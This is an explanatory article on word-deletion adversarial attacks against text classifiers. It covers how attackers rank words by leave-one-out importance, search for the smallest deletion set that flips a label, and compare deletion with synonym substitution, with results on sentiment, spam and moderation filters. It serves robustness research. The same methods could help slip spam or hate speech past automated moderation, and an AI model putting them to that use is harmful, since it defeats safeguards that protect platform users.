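# Word deletion in adversarial attacks on text classifiers, and whether the meaning survives

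## What is a word-deletion attack, and what is it supposed to leave unchanged?

A word-deletion attack removes words from a text to make a text classifier change its decision. Most adversarial attacks on language software instead replace words with similar ones. In either case, the attacker wants people to still understand the text and label it as they did before. Deletion makes this hard because it leaves nothing in the word's place to carry part of its meaning, as a synonym would.

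### The classifier and the attacker

A text classifier assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023), a work on provable defences, describes the usual steps. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and brings it to a fixed length by cutting off the end of a long text or adding padding tokens to a short one. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and a neural network maps the vectors to a label.

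The last layer of such a network usually gives one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of class y is exp(o_y) divided by the sum of exp(o_k) over all classes k, where o_k is the logit of class k. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12, so the classifier outputs the first class.

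Seeing these numbers helps an attacker a lot. Suppose that removing one word lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.70. The label has not changed, but the attacker now knows that the word mattered and can try removing a second one with it. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) assume this kind of access in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, which introduced a well-known substitution attack called TextFooler. Their attacker knows nothing about the model's architecture, parameters or training data, but can submit texts and see the predicted class and its confidence score. They call this setting black-box, while Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, call access to scores grey-box. In the stricter hard-label setting, which *PivotAttack* (2026) addresses, each query returns only the predicted class, and the attacker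 has a limited number of queries. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, consider this setting more realistic. In all these settings, the model under attack is called the victim classifier.

In text classification, an adversarial example is a slightly altered text that changes the victim classifier's decision although the right answer should stay the same. The term comes from image recognition, where noise too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable, so the definition for text can't require the change to be invisible. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong class, while in an untargeted attack any wrong class will do. With only two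 classes, there is no difference between them.

### Taking words out

A word-level attack can change a sentence in four ways. In "The vaccine does not cause infertility", substitution might replace "vaccine" with "jab", and insertion might add "new" before "vaccine". Reordering keeps the same words but changes their order, and deletion removes one or more of them. Zhang and colleagues hold that these four operations cover almost every modification that attacks make to a text. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) found substitution by far the most popular choice in their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*.

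Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, gave deletion a compact formal statement. Let e be a text of N words and L(e) the label that the model gives it. Choose a set D of words from e, remove them all, and write e − D for what remains. The task is to find the smallest D that changes the label:

minimise |D| subject to L(e − D) ≠ L(e),

where |D| is the number of words removed. The six words of the vaccine sentence allow 63 choices of D, counting the one that removes everything. Twenty words allow more than a million. No practical attack on a text of ordinary length tries them all, and most first rank the words by their effect on the victim's score.

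This formula does not take meaning into account. Li and colleagues did not need it to, because they wanted to explain a model's decisions, not cause errors. In one of their experiments, on hotel reviews with separate ratings for rooms, service, value and location, their method tended to erase phrases about the aspect being rated. Deleting a complaint about the rooms ought to change the predicted rating for rooms. They noted that adversarial examples serve a different purpose, which is to expose flaws in a model, and usually look very similar to real inputs. The same small set D is therefore an explanation if the shortened text warrants the new label, and an attack only if the old label is still correct for that text.

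### Deletion, masking and missing letters

Deleting a word shortens the text and brings together the words on either side of it. When "not" is deleted from "The vaccine does not cause infertility", "cause" moves from fifth place to fourth, next to "does". If the system pads inputs to a fixed length, one more padding token appears at the end. Masking instead replaces the word with a placeholder, as in "The vaccine does ___ cause infertility", so every other word keeps its position and the input shows that something is missing.

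The research literature often blurs deletion and masking. Jin and colleagues use a backslash, as in "X without w", for a sentence that is one word shorter. Fazla and colleagues use nearly the same notation when they measure a word's importance, but there they replace the word with a mask token, and they allow words to be removed only in the attack itself. Zhang and colleagues define deletion as leaving fewer words, yet their defence represents a deleted word by setting its vector to zero, which leaves an empty slot and is closer to masking. The distinction affects how to interpret a result, because a victim model can score a shortened sentence and a masked one differently. A human reader may also take the shortened sentence for a complete one, but is unlikely to overlook a blank.

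Character deletion is also different from word deletion, and *Modeling the Attack* (2025), a study of detectors for AI-generated text, lists the two at separate levels of its taxonomy. Tonni, Faustini and Dras, in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, give the example of a film review in which "graced" has become "gaced". A reader can take this for an ordinary typo and recover the word, and a spelling checker can often correct it. If a whole word is deleted and the rest are spelled correctly, a spelling checker will find no error.

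### What should stay the same

Jin and colleagues, who introduced TextFooler, set three conditions for an attack besides fooling the victim model: people should give the altered text the same label as the original, they should judge that it has the same meaning, and it should read as natural, grammatical language. They complained that earlier methods barely met all three. Among the methods that produce unnatural sentences, they named the single-word erasure of Li and colleagues, along with misspellings and the insertion or removal of phrases.

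This criticism is a little unfair to Li and colleagues, who never offered erasure as a way to deceive a reader. It is still a reasonable warning about deletion, because many English words hold a sentence together grammatically. TextFooler only replaces words, but it still protects the grammar by removing very common words such as "the", "when" and "none" from its list of targets before attacking. "None" is also a negation, so the filter happens to protect a little meaning too.

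Jin and colleagues state these conditions formally as F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε, where F is the victim, X the original text, X_adv the altered one, Sim an automatic similarity score and ε a minimum. This formal version leaves out the label a person would give, so they turned to human judges, using 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered items from a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The judges' labels for original and altered texts agreed in 92% of cases for the reviews and 85% for the sentence pairs. On a scale where 1 means similar, 0.5 ambiguous and 0 dissimilar, the judges rated closeness of meaning at 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the sentence pairs. Grammar scores, out of 5, fell only slightly, from 4.22 to 4.01 for the reviews and from 4.50 to 4.27 for the sentence pairs. These are good results for substitution under tight rules about synonyms and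 parts of speech, but they are not evidence about deletion, because it has no replacement word for such rules to constrain.

Two of the three conditions are easy to confuse. *Meaning preservation* requires the altered text to mean the same as the original. *Label preservation* requires only that the correct class stay the same, even if some of the meaning is lost. Xu and colleagues explain that visual similarity is enough to preserve an image's label, because a slightly noisy panda is still a panda. But adding a single "not" to a sentence can reverse its sentiment while leaving it looking almost the same. They add that attacks would be trivial without a condition on the label, because an attacker could replace "amazing" with "awful" and claim to have fooled a sentiment classifier. An earlier survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), expressed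 the same requirement in terms of the "should-be" output, since an adversarial example loses its purpose if that output changes along with the model's.

Xu and colleagues consider whether the label survives to be inherently a matter of human judgement, and some published examples show why. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) illustrates word-level attacks with a sentence in which a sexist slur is replaced by "knuckleheads", and the model no longer predicts hate speech. The paper counts this as a mistake by the model, but one could also argue that replacing the slur removed much of the hatred.

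The problem is fairly common. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people reviews, including some altered by nine word-based attacks, none of which works by deletion alone. Participants gave the expected label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. The gap of about 17 percentage points is a better estimate of the attacks' effect than the 28% of altered texts that received another label.

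### How the conditions come apart

A single short sentence is enough to show that deletion can affect the conditions differently. The table shows the effect of deleting one word from the vaccine sentence. The last two columns give the correct label, as a person would assign it, when sorting texts by topic and when sorting claims into true and false.

| Word removed | Result | Grammatical? | Same meaning? | Topic label | True/false label |
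|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| does | The vaccine not cause infertility. | No | Yes, for most readers | Health, as before | True, as before |
| infertility | The vaccine does not cause. | No | No, the claim is incomplete | Health, as before | Nothing left to check |
| not | The vaccine does cause infertility. | Yes | No, it says the opposite | Health, as before | False instead of true |

In the last row, D is as small as possible, since only "not" is deleted from the six words, and the result is still good English. But the deletion reverses the meaning, so a fact-checking classifier that labels the original true and the shortened version false has made no mistake, and this is not an adversarial example for that task. If a topic classifier switches from health to sport after the same deletion, it has made a mistake, because the attack preserved the correct label even though it reversed the meaning.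 Whether an attack preserves the label therefore depends on the task, unlike whether it preserves the meaning, which depends only on the two texts.

Deletion can also do milder harm. Removing "French" from "The French dialogue is dreadful" leaves a sentence that is fluent and still negative, but the criticism now applies to all the dialogue. The correct label can change even when the meaning stays much the same. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Deleting "bloody" from "The bloody bus is late" has the same effect for a classifier that detects swearing, because the sentence still reports the same fact but no longer contains a swear word.

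Morris and colleagues use a somewhat longer list of conditions: meaning, grammar, overlap in characters with the original, and nothing that would make a reader suspect tampering. They classify attacks that insert or remove words as aiming to meet all four, whether or not the attacks succeed. The wording of the question also matters when people judge whether the meaning survived. Only a few earlier studies of attacks had asked people about meaning, and those often asked them to rate how "similar" two texts were. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar when they differ in only a few words, even if the meaning has changed. They would instead ask directly whether the change preserved the meaning. If two sentences differ by one "not", people could easily answer the two questions differently.

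### Why moderation makes this practical

Which conditions matter most depends on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to get a forbidden message past a filter needs readers to still understand it. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of hate speech that may pass the filter but has a negligible effect on people because they no longer perceive it as hateful. Fluency can matter less. Tonni and colleagues cite an argument that an offensive post can be visibly edited as long as the offence is still clear. A sentence with a small word missing might therefore work in such a post but not in a fake review or phishing email, which also has to look natural.

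Platforms automate many of these decisions. The European Commission's public database of moderation decisions under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, held about 3.8 billion entries from 367 platforms for a six-month period in 2026, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. The entries cover product listings and other material besides text, so they indicate the scale of automation, not the number of texts judged by classifiers. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would do more of the enforcement on its apps over the next few years. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relies on Financial Times reporting, the company had already handed roughly half of its human moderation requests to large language models in 2025 and by June planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of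 2026.

How well these systems work is in dispute. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that staff complain the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, while in Meta's own tests they made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers. An average error rate does not measure how well a system handles text that someone has altered to get past it. The attack studies don't settle this for Meta's new systems either, because Jin and colleagues and Fazla and colleagues attacked older and much smaller classifiers, including BERT, a language model from 2018.

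## Why can deleting a word flip a decision when replacing it cannot?

A synonym usually moves a classifier's output in the same direction as the word it replaces. If "excellent" makes a classifier more likely to label a film review positive, "superb" probably does too. Deleting the word removes its effect altogether, which can change the decision in a close case. This is easiest to see in a classifier that gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights.

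### Adding up weights

Suppose such a classifier labels a review positive if the weights of its words sum to more than 0, and negative otherwise. The review is "Overall the plot is dull but the acting is good". "Overall" weighs +0.5, "dull" −2.0, "good" +1.8 and every other word 0. All weights in this example are invented. The sum is +0.3, so the label is positive. The table shows what happens when an attacker changes only the first word.

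| First word | Its weight | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| overall | +0.5 | +0.3 | Positive |
| altogether | +0.4 | +0.2 | Positive |
| generally | +0.35 | +0.15 | Positive |
| (deleted) | none | −0.2 | Negative |

"Overall" expresses no opinion about the film, so a person who thought the review mildly favourable would still think so with the word removed. The flip is therefore the model's error, and the shortened review is an adversarial example. The model could have learned a weight like this if favourable reviews in the training data happened to contain "overall" more often than unfavourable ones did. A word that is associated with one class in the training texts but has no bearing on the right answer is a spurious cue.

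The same arithmetic works for any word. Let s be the sum for a text that the classifier labels positive, w the weight of the word under attack and v the weight of its replacement. Substitution leaves s − w + v, and deletion leaves s − w, the same as a replacement with a weight of 0. With s = 0.3 and w = 0.5, a replacement flips the decision only if v is 0.2 or less, and both synonyms have weights above that.

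The example depends on a narrow margin. If "good" weighed +2.5, the sum would be +1.0, and deleting "overall" would still leave it positive, at +0.5. To flip that decision, an attacker would have to delete several minor words or one that strongly affects the classifier, and such a word often matters to readers too.

### Lost evidence and spurious cues

Deleting "good" from the original review lowers the sum to −1.5, and the decision flips again. This time the classifier has made no mistake, because the deletion removed the only praise. The remaining text, "Overall the plot is dull but the acting is", contains only a complaint, and most people willing to label an unfinished sentence would call it negative.

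Removing "good" lowers the victim model's score by 1.8, while removing "overall" lowers it by 0.5. The scores don't measure whether a deletion changes the text's correct label, so an attacker who chooses the largest drop will delete "good" first and may change that label.

Li and colleagues erased words one at a time from film-review sentences and measured the change in the probability of the correct label. For their best model, a network that processes each sentence in both directions, the words whose removal lowered that probability most included "masterpiece", "sweetest", "dreadful" and "pathetic", which a person would also use to judge the review.

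They also listed words whose removal improved the model's prediction, such as "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a review labelled negative, and "skip" in a favourable review that recommends skipping work to see the film. In both cases the word's usual sentiment pushed the prediction the wrong way, although it should have counted for little in that context. Li and colleagues found the same problem with "happy" in "happy ending", where the word describes the plot rather than the film's quality.

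An attacker needs the reverse situation, in which a misplaced cue happens to support the right answer. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a favourable review positive, but only because of "happy" in "happy ending". Deleting that word would change the label but leave the reviewer's opinion intact. The examples from Li and colleagues make this plausible, though they don't show how common it is. Their model chose the correct grade of sentiment out of five only 52.6% of the time, so a stronger classifier may well make fewer such errors.

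### Words with no usable synonym

Substitution can also fail because the attack finds no suitable replacement. TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, considers at most the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors designed for finding synonyms. Each candidate must have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.7 (1 means that the two vectors point the same way). The altered sentence must then pass a separate similarity check. If no candidate passes, the word stays as it is. Raising the 50-word limit or lowering the 0.7 threshold would give the attack more candidates, but they would be further from the original meaning.

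Negations and function words such as "the" are hard to replace even without these rules, and TextFooler skips many of them because they are on its list of protected words. Deletion needs no candidate replacements, so it can remove any word in the text. But some deletions, such as removing "not" from the vaccine sentence, aren't valid attacks.

Replacing a number or a name can also change the facts. In "The 1998 bridge collapse killed twelve people", any other year makes the sentence false, while deleting "1998" only makes it less specific. For a fact-checking classifier, deletion could therefore preserve the correct label where substitution would not. Names have the same problem because the words most similar to a person's name are mostly other people's names.

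Substitution attacks do replace proper nouns and abbreviations when their rules permit it. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) compares three such attacks and reports that all of them generally did so. On film reviews, the paper's own attack changed "mr" to "mister", which is harmless, while a competing attack changed it to "love". One of the two changed "tears" to "crying" and the other changed it to "greed". Whether a word has a usable synonym therefore depends partly on how strict the attacker is.

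### Neighbours, positions and unfamiliar text

Most modern classifiers are sensitive to word order, so deleting a word does more than subtract its weight. In their work on provable defences, Zhang and colleagues treat substitution as a change to the words' vectors alone, and deletion as a change to both the vectors and the positions.

Deleting "the" from "Like it or not, the good acting saves this film" gives "Like it or not, good acting saves this film", which is still grammatical and favourable. But a classifier that ignores commas and scores pairs of adjacent words now scores the pair "not good". In this case the damage comes from that new pair, and the loss of "the" itself hardly matters. Replacing "the" with "this" or "some" would have kept "not" and "good" apart.

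A word's position can matter even when its neighbours are harmless. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, built six filters, one of which represents an email as 350 positions with 50 numbers each. It feeds all 17,500 numbers into the next layer through separate connections. Deleting a word shifts some of the other words by one place, so they pass through different connections, whereas replacing a word leaves the others in place.

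Finally, classifiers mostly learn from complete texts, so their training does little to determine how they treat fragments. Zhang and colleagues tested a method called Input Reduction, which repeatedly removes the word that matters least to the prediction. It lowered accuracy by an average of about 52 percentage points across three datasets and two types of model, even though it spares the most important words for as long as possible. The shortened texts may have become too unlike the training data for the models to handle, or many small losses of evidence may have added up. We can't tell which explanation is right from the accuracy figures alone.

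### Whether replacement really cannot do it

The "cannot" in this section's title is too strong, because the worked example shows it for only one word and two synonyms. Instead of changing "overall", the attacker could have replaced "good" with "decent". If "decent" weighs +1.4, the sum falls to −0.1 and the decision flips, although the review still praises the acting. Replacing a heavily weighted word with a slightly weaker synonym can change the sum as much as deleting a lightly weighted word.

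An attacker who can use any word could write "Here the plot is dull but the acting is good", which is a natural sentence. If "here" has a weight of 0, the sum is −0.2, the same as with deletion. "Sadly", with a weight of −0.7, would lower the sum to −0.9. In an additive classifier, an unrestricted replacement can always match the effect of deletion if some word has a weight of 0, and can have a larger effect if some word counts towards the other class. The second possibility may explain why loose attacks choose words like "greed" and "love", which carry strong sentiment.

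Replacing a word with a neutral filler imitates deletion less exactly in a classifier that is sensitive to word order. The filler removes the original word's contribution but still separates its neighbours, so it would not have produced "not good" in the earlier example. Some other replacement might flip that decision, but through a different mechanism from deletion.

Deletion therefore has an advantage only over *restricted* replacement. This case still matters, because attackers usually restrict replacements to keep the meaning. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, since a synonym list is meant to preserve each word's meaning, while a deletion attack without an equivalent rule can remove any word, including "good" or "not".

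### More options and a limited search

Adding deletion to an attack that already substitutes words can't lower its success rate if the attack tries every altered text available to it. All the texts it could try before are still available, so it finds every flip it found before, and the new texts made by deletion may produce others.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) ran this kind of exhaustive test on short film reviews in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind the provable defences above.) They measured exhaustive accuracy, the share of sentences for which the model gave the right label to every variant their rules allowed. A normally trained model was right on 82.4% of the unaltered sentences. When the rules allowed up to two duplicated words and up to two synonyms, its exhaustive accuracy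 was 47.9%. When they also allowed up to two deletions of stop words (very common words such as "and", "the" and "is"), it fell to 42.4%.

The 5.5-point difference comes from sentences that survived every permitted mix of duplicates and synonyms but not every mix that could include a deletion. This is fairly direct evidence that deletion can flip decisions that restricted replacement cannot, at least in combination with other changes. The rules assume that the correct label stays the same, which is reasonable for many stop words but not guaranteed. One of the paper's examples reduces "They are at school" to "They school".

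Deletion was also a less powerful addition than duplication. When deletions and synonyms were already allowed, exhaustive accuracy was 64.4%, and allowing duplicated words lowered it by another 22 points. The additive example suggests why. Writing "dull" twice subtracts another 2.0 from the sum, while most stop words probably have small weights, so deleting them changes the sum little.

Few attacks can try every variant of a text. A 56-word sentence can have as many as 68,002 variants with up to four deletions and two synonyms, and longer texts or looser rules soon make the number unmanageable. Attacks therefore often use beam search, which keeps only a few of the most promising partial solutions at each step. Adding deletion to such a search can make the attack worse.

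Allowing deletion can make an attack fail where replacement alone would succeed. Suppose an attack may make two changes and keeps only the best partial solution after the first. The classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.90, and the attack succeeds if this falls below 0.50. With replacement only, the best first change lowers it to 0.70 and a second lowers it to 0.45, so the attack succeeds. If deletion is also allowed, deleting one word lowers the probability to 0.60, so the search keeps that version and discards the replacement. If no second change to the shortened text gets below 0.55, the attack fails, even though the successful pair of replacements was still allowed. Keeping two partial solutions would have avoided this. A limit on queries can have a similar effect, because each deletion tried leaves one fewer query for replacements.

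Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni also measured how much a limited search misses. They attacked the same normally trained model with HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients (the rates at which its error changes with its input) to guide a beam search. When they allowed deletion as well as duplicating words and substituting synonyms, accuracy under HotFlip fell by only 1 point, from 55.8% to 54.8%, compared with 5.5 points in the exhaustive test. HotFlip therefore found few of the extra flips that deletion made possible.

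Fazla and colleagues added deletion to a beam-search attack called BeamAttack, and suggest that removal may be the best strategy in "more challenging cases". The arithmetic above makes this plausible, but they did not run the same attack without deletion to measure its contribution.

### Deletion and substitution on the same texts

Hotoğlu and colleagues provide the most detailed recent comparison. They attacked their six filters with the same emails, deleting words or replacing them with synonyms or an "unknown" token, which stands for any word outside the filter's vocabulary. The unknown token is a roughly neutral replacement and works much like masking. They chose which words to change in three ways. The first, spam weights, feeds each word by itself to one of the filters and records how spam-like the filter rates it. The second, Replace One, puts the unknown token in place of each word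 in an email and measures the change in the score. The third uses the weights that a filter's attention layer gives to the words, and its results were similar to those of Replace One.

For the first two methods, the table gives the percentage of emails from the Enron collection that each filter classified correctly. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Filter | No attack | Spam weights: deletion | Spam weights: synonyms | Spam weights: unknown token | Replace One: deletion | Replace One: synonyms | Replace One: unknown token |
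|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.56 | 65.35 | 96.34 | 55.38 | 96.71 | 95.09 | 82.47 |
| Dense | 98.40 | 79.58 | 96.83 | 81.08 | 93.74 | 95.09 | 74.88 |
| CNN | 98.90 | 77.58 | 97.14 | 88.82 | 95.03 | 95.02 | 81.17 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.08 | 80.49 | 97.42 | 76.32 | 95.85 | 94.57 | 90.48 |
| Transformer | 97.17 | 85.66 | 96.57 | 85.60 | 90.55 | 96.13 | 88.55 |
| DistilBERT | 97.31 | 81.26 | 93.82 | 55.38 | 87.96 | 93.37 | 90.36 |

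When words were chosen by spam weights, deleting them lowered accuracy by 11 to 34 points, while replacing them with synonyms lowered it by at most 4. Part of the difference arose because many of the chosen words had no synonym, so the synonym attack changed fewer words. Being able to target those words is an advantage of deletion for an attacker, but it also means the figures don't show how much harm deleting a word does compared with replacing the same word.

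Nearly all the additional errors were spam emails that passed as legitimate after the attack removed their most spam-like words. Some of those emails may no longer have contained much of a sales pitch or a scam, but they all still count as errors in the accuracy figures because the label stays "spam" whatever the attack removes.

Under Replace One, the gap between deletion and synonym replacement mostly narrows. Deletion was still clearly stronger against the transformer and DistilBERT (a small pre-trained language model), but it was slightly weaker against both LSTM filters and tied on the CNN. The individual numbers need some caution because the synonym results for the LSTM and dense filters are identical down to the count of each type of error, which could be a copying mistake. Even so, the choice of words clearly matters a great deal. Deletion left the LSTM filter with 65% accuracy under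 spam weights and 97% under Replace One.

The results for the unknown token confirm that replacing a word can do as much damage as deleting it, or more, if the replacement doesn't have to preserve the meaning. Against the LSTM filter, replacing words with the unknown token was the stronger attack under all three methods. Against the CNN, which examines three words at a time, deletion did more damage with spam weights, as expected if it matters that deletion gives words new neighbours. But the unknown token did more damage under Replace One. That method selects words by the effect of replacing them with the unknown token, so it favours attacks that use the token, and neither result isolates the effect of neighbours.

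In other experiments, replacing a word worked better than deleting it. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attacked three models that use tweets and market data to predict whether a share price will rise or fall. An attacker can't edit other people's tweets, so each attack added a copy of a real tweet with one word changed. Replacing the word flipped 11.8% to 19.7% of the correct predictions, depending on the model and the search method. In a simulation of trading on one model's predictions, the attacks cost an investor an extra 23% to 32% of the starting sum over about two years. The 32% loss came from replacement, so deletion apparently did less damage.

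The set-up probably made deletion less effective. The input also included the original tweet, so a word deleted from the copy was still in the input, while a replacement could add something new. The synonyms were also rather loose. In one example, details "expected to be filled in" became details "expected to be exercised in".

The gap was larger in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. TextFooler's synonyms left the models with 0% to 22% accuracy, while Input Reduction's deletions left them with 31% to 57% on the same datasets. But TextFooler starts with the words that matter most and Input Reduction with those that matter least, so these results mainly compare how the two attacks choose words.

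Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni avoided that problem by trying every permitted change. They took models trained in several ways and raised the limit on stop-word deletions from one to four, then did the same for synonym substitutions. For their two most robust models, the extra deletions reduced exhaustive accuracy by 1.1 and 1.6 points, and the extra substitutions reduced it by 1.4 and 2.1. Substitutions reduced accuracy slightly more, but the attack also had more of them to try. A word may have several synonyms but can be deleted in only one way, and the attack could delete only stop words.

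## How does an attack choose which words to delete?

Most attacks rank the words of a text by how much each one contributes to the victim model's prediction, then change the highest-ranked words until the label flips. They usually measure this contribution by leave-one-out importance, which is how much the model's score for the class it originally predicted falls when that word is missing.

### Leaving out one word at a time

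For a word w in a text S, Fazla and colleagues write this measure as

I(w) = o_y(S) − o_y(S \ w),

where o_y is the victim's logit for the correct class y, and S \ w stands for the text without w. In the additive review classifier from the previous section, a word's importance is just its weight. An attacker needs one query for the original text and one for each word. That makes about 48 queries for the fact-checking texts in their experiments, which average 47 words, and 315 for the news articles, which average 314.

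Using probabilities instead of logits can change how the words are ranked. Suppose the victim gives its chosen class a logit of 3 and the only other class a logit of 1. Removing word A lowers both logits by 1, so the formula gives A an importance of 1. But the probability of the chosen class stays at 0.88, because it depends only on the gap between the logits. Removing word B leaves the first logit at 3 and raises the second to 2. B's importance is then 0, although the probability falls to 0.73 and B is the better target. *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024* (Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter, 2024) describes the first version of the same attack. It gives the logit formula in the text but subtracts probabilities in the pseudocode.

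Some scoring methods also give extra weight to a word whose deletion alone flips the label. In *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, Samanta and Mehta (2017) score a word by how much its deletion lowers the original class's probability, as long as the label stays the same. If the label changes, the score is the new class's probability plus the original class's probability before the deletion. With two classes, a word that flips the label scores at least 1 and any other word scores at most 0.5, so the words that flip the label rank first.

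For texts of several paragraphs, Samanta and Mehta suggest using the model's gradients instead of querying the model separately for every word. A single backward pass computes the gradients for all the words at once, but the attacker needs access to the model's internals or to a similar model. The gradients also only approximate the effect of deleting a word, because a deletion is a large change that also moves the neighbouring words. Li and colleagues object that ranking inputs by such derivatives assumes that the decision score is a linear combination of the inputs.

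Using gradients does not always save time. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, searched a large training set for phrases that influence a classifier. The search took 116 hours with gradients and 107 hours by blanking out words one at a time, and about 80% of the phrases were the same.

### The first removal attacks

Liang and colleagues also made one of the first attacks to delete words, though they combined deletion with inserting phrases and altering words. They mainly attacked a network that processes text character by character and sorts short encyclopaedia entries into 14 classes, such as company, building and film. To find the influential words in an entry without using gradients, they replaced each word in turn with spaces of the same length. They did not delete words at this stage because the network is sensitive to the structure of a text.

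One entry describes *Edward & Mrs. Simpson*, a "seven-part British television series", which the network classed as a film with 95.5% confidence. Blanking out "television" lowered the confidence to 53.3%, and blanking out "British" lowered it to 68.6%. Liang and colleagues then deleted "British", and the confidence fell to 60.5%, a drop of 35 points from the original, compared with 27 when the word was blanked out. This is a single text and a rather unusual kind of network, but it shows that a score from blanking out a word can underestimate the effect of deleting it.

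They passed over "television", despite its higher score, because they deleted only words in a supplementary role, such as an inessential adjective or adverb. This rule protects the meaning but excludes many of the most effective deletions. The method still needed some human effort, and one adversarial text took about 15 minutes to produce.

Deleting "British" did not change the label, and Liang and colleagues concede that removal alone often fails to do so. Of their 26 attacks on this network, 15 included one deletion, and only one attack succeeded by deletion alone. Deletion alone also succeeded against a different network, which sorts opinion texts into objective and subjective. Deleting the first item, "promotion of world security", from a list of political aims changed the decision from objective, at 87.8%, to subjective, at 69.3%. The remaining list is grammatical and reads much like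 the original, though it has one aim fewer.

Samanta and Mehta automated the whole procedure. Their attack goes through the words in order of importance and deletes any adverb with a "considerably high" score, though they do not specify the threshold. For any other word, it picks a candidate from a pool of synonyms, typos that are themselves valid words, and words typical of the film's genre. If the word is an adjective and the candidate is an adverb, the attack inserts the candidate before the word. Otherwise, it replaces the word with the candidate. It checks the label after each change and stops as soon as the label flips.

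The rule targets adverbs because they mostly add emphasis, and a sentence is often still grammatical without them. But many grammars and taggers also class "not" and "never" as adverbs, so the rule allows deletions that can reverse a sentence's meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a favourable review of a vampire film, "an interesting 2 hours" becomes "an 2 hours". This breaks the rule, because "interesting" is an adjective. It also removes one of the reviewer's compliments and leaves an ungrammatical phrase.

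On film reviews, this attack lowered a classifier's accuracy from 74.5% to 32.6%. The drop is the combined effect of all three operations, and Samanta and Mehta do not report how many of the changes were deletions.

### Searching for the smallest set of words

An attack that goes down a ranked list is greedy. It takes what looks best at each step and may delete more words than it needs to. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports a proof that a greedy attack on two common kinds of neural text classifier achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible effect. That may still be too little to change the classifier's decision.

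To explain a classifier's decisions, Li and colleagues instead looked for the smallest set D of words whose removal changes the label, which is the problem stated in the first section. Their hotel reviews averaged 120 words, and a review of that length has more than 10³⁶ possible sets, too many to check. They therefore trained a second model, called a policy, to find an approximate solution.

The policy goes through the text one word at a time. It takes the classifier's internal representation of each word and outputs a probability of deleting that word. After the last word, the classifier labels the remaining text. If the label has changed, the policy receives a reward of 1/|D|, where |D| is the number of deleted words. Otherwise the reward is 0. Changing the label with one deletion therefore gives a reward of 1, while doing so with four gives 0.25.

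Li and colleagues also subtract a penalty that favours deleting words in unbroken phrases. Let z_t be 1 if the policy deletes word t and 0 if it keeps it. The penalty is

γ × the sum of |z_t − z_(t−1)| over the words of each sentence,

which is a constant γ times the number of switches between keeping and deleting. The table shows the result for words in the middle of a sentence, with an invented γ of 0.1.

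| Words deleted | Label changes? | Reward for the flip | Switches | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | Yes | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Two separate words | Yes | 0.5 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Three words in a row | Yes | 0.33 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Three separate words | Yes | 0.33 | 6 | −0.27 |
| One word | No | 0 | 2 | −0.2 |

With this γ, a three-word phrase scores better than two separate words, so the policy no longer strictly minimizes the size of D. This suits explanation, because a phrase is easier to interpret than scattered words. Deleting a whole phrase may also help an attacker by leaving better grammar than deleting parts of two phrases, but it removes more of the content.

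To train the policy, Li and colleagues sampled a series of keep-or-delete decisions for a review and computed the total reward. They made those decisions more likely if the reward was higher than another network had predicted for the review, and less likely if it was lower. They did not change the classifier during training. An attacker who sees only the classifier's scores could not use the method unchanged, because the policy needs the classifier's internal representations.

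Their data came from about 870,000 TripAdvisor reviews in which guests rated each aspect of the hotel from 1 to 5. Guests who like the rooms tend to like everything else too, which would make it hard to tell which aspect a classifier was responding to. So for each aspect, they selected the 50,000 reviews in which its rating differed most from the average of the others. In one review, a guest praises the clean room and friendly staff but complains about a high rate and an extra charge for internet access. A good explanation of the review's rating for value would include only the complaint.

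With a memory network, which uses attention to weight words and sentences, the method mostly deleted phrases about the aspect being rated. With a bidirectional LSTM, it had to delete more words and sometimes removed passages about other aspects. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the memory network was the better model. The LSTM predicted the right rating for rooms only 29.8% of the time, so its errors probably explain some of the stray deletions.

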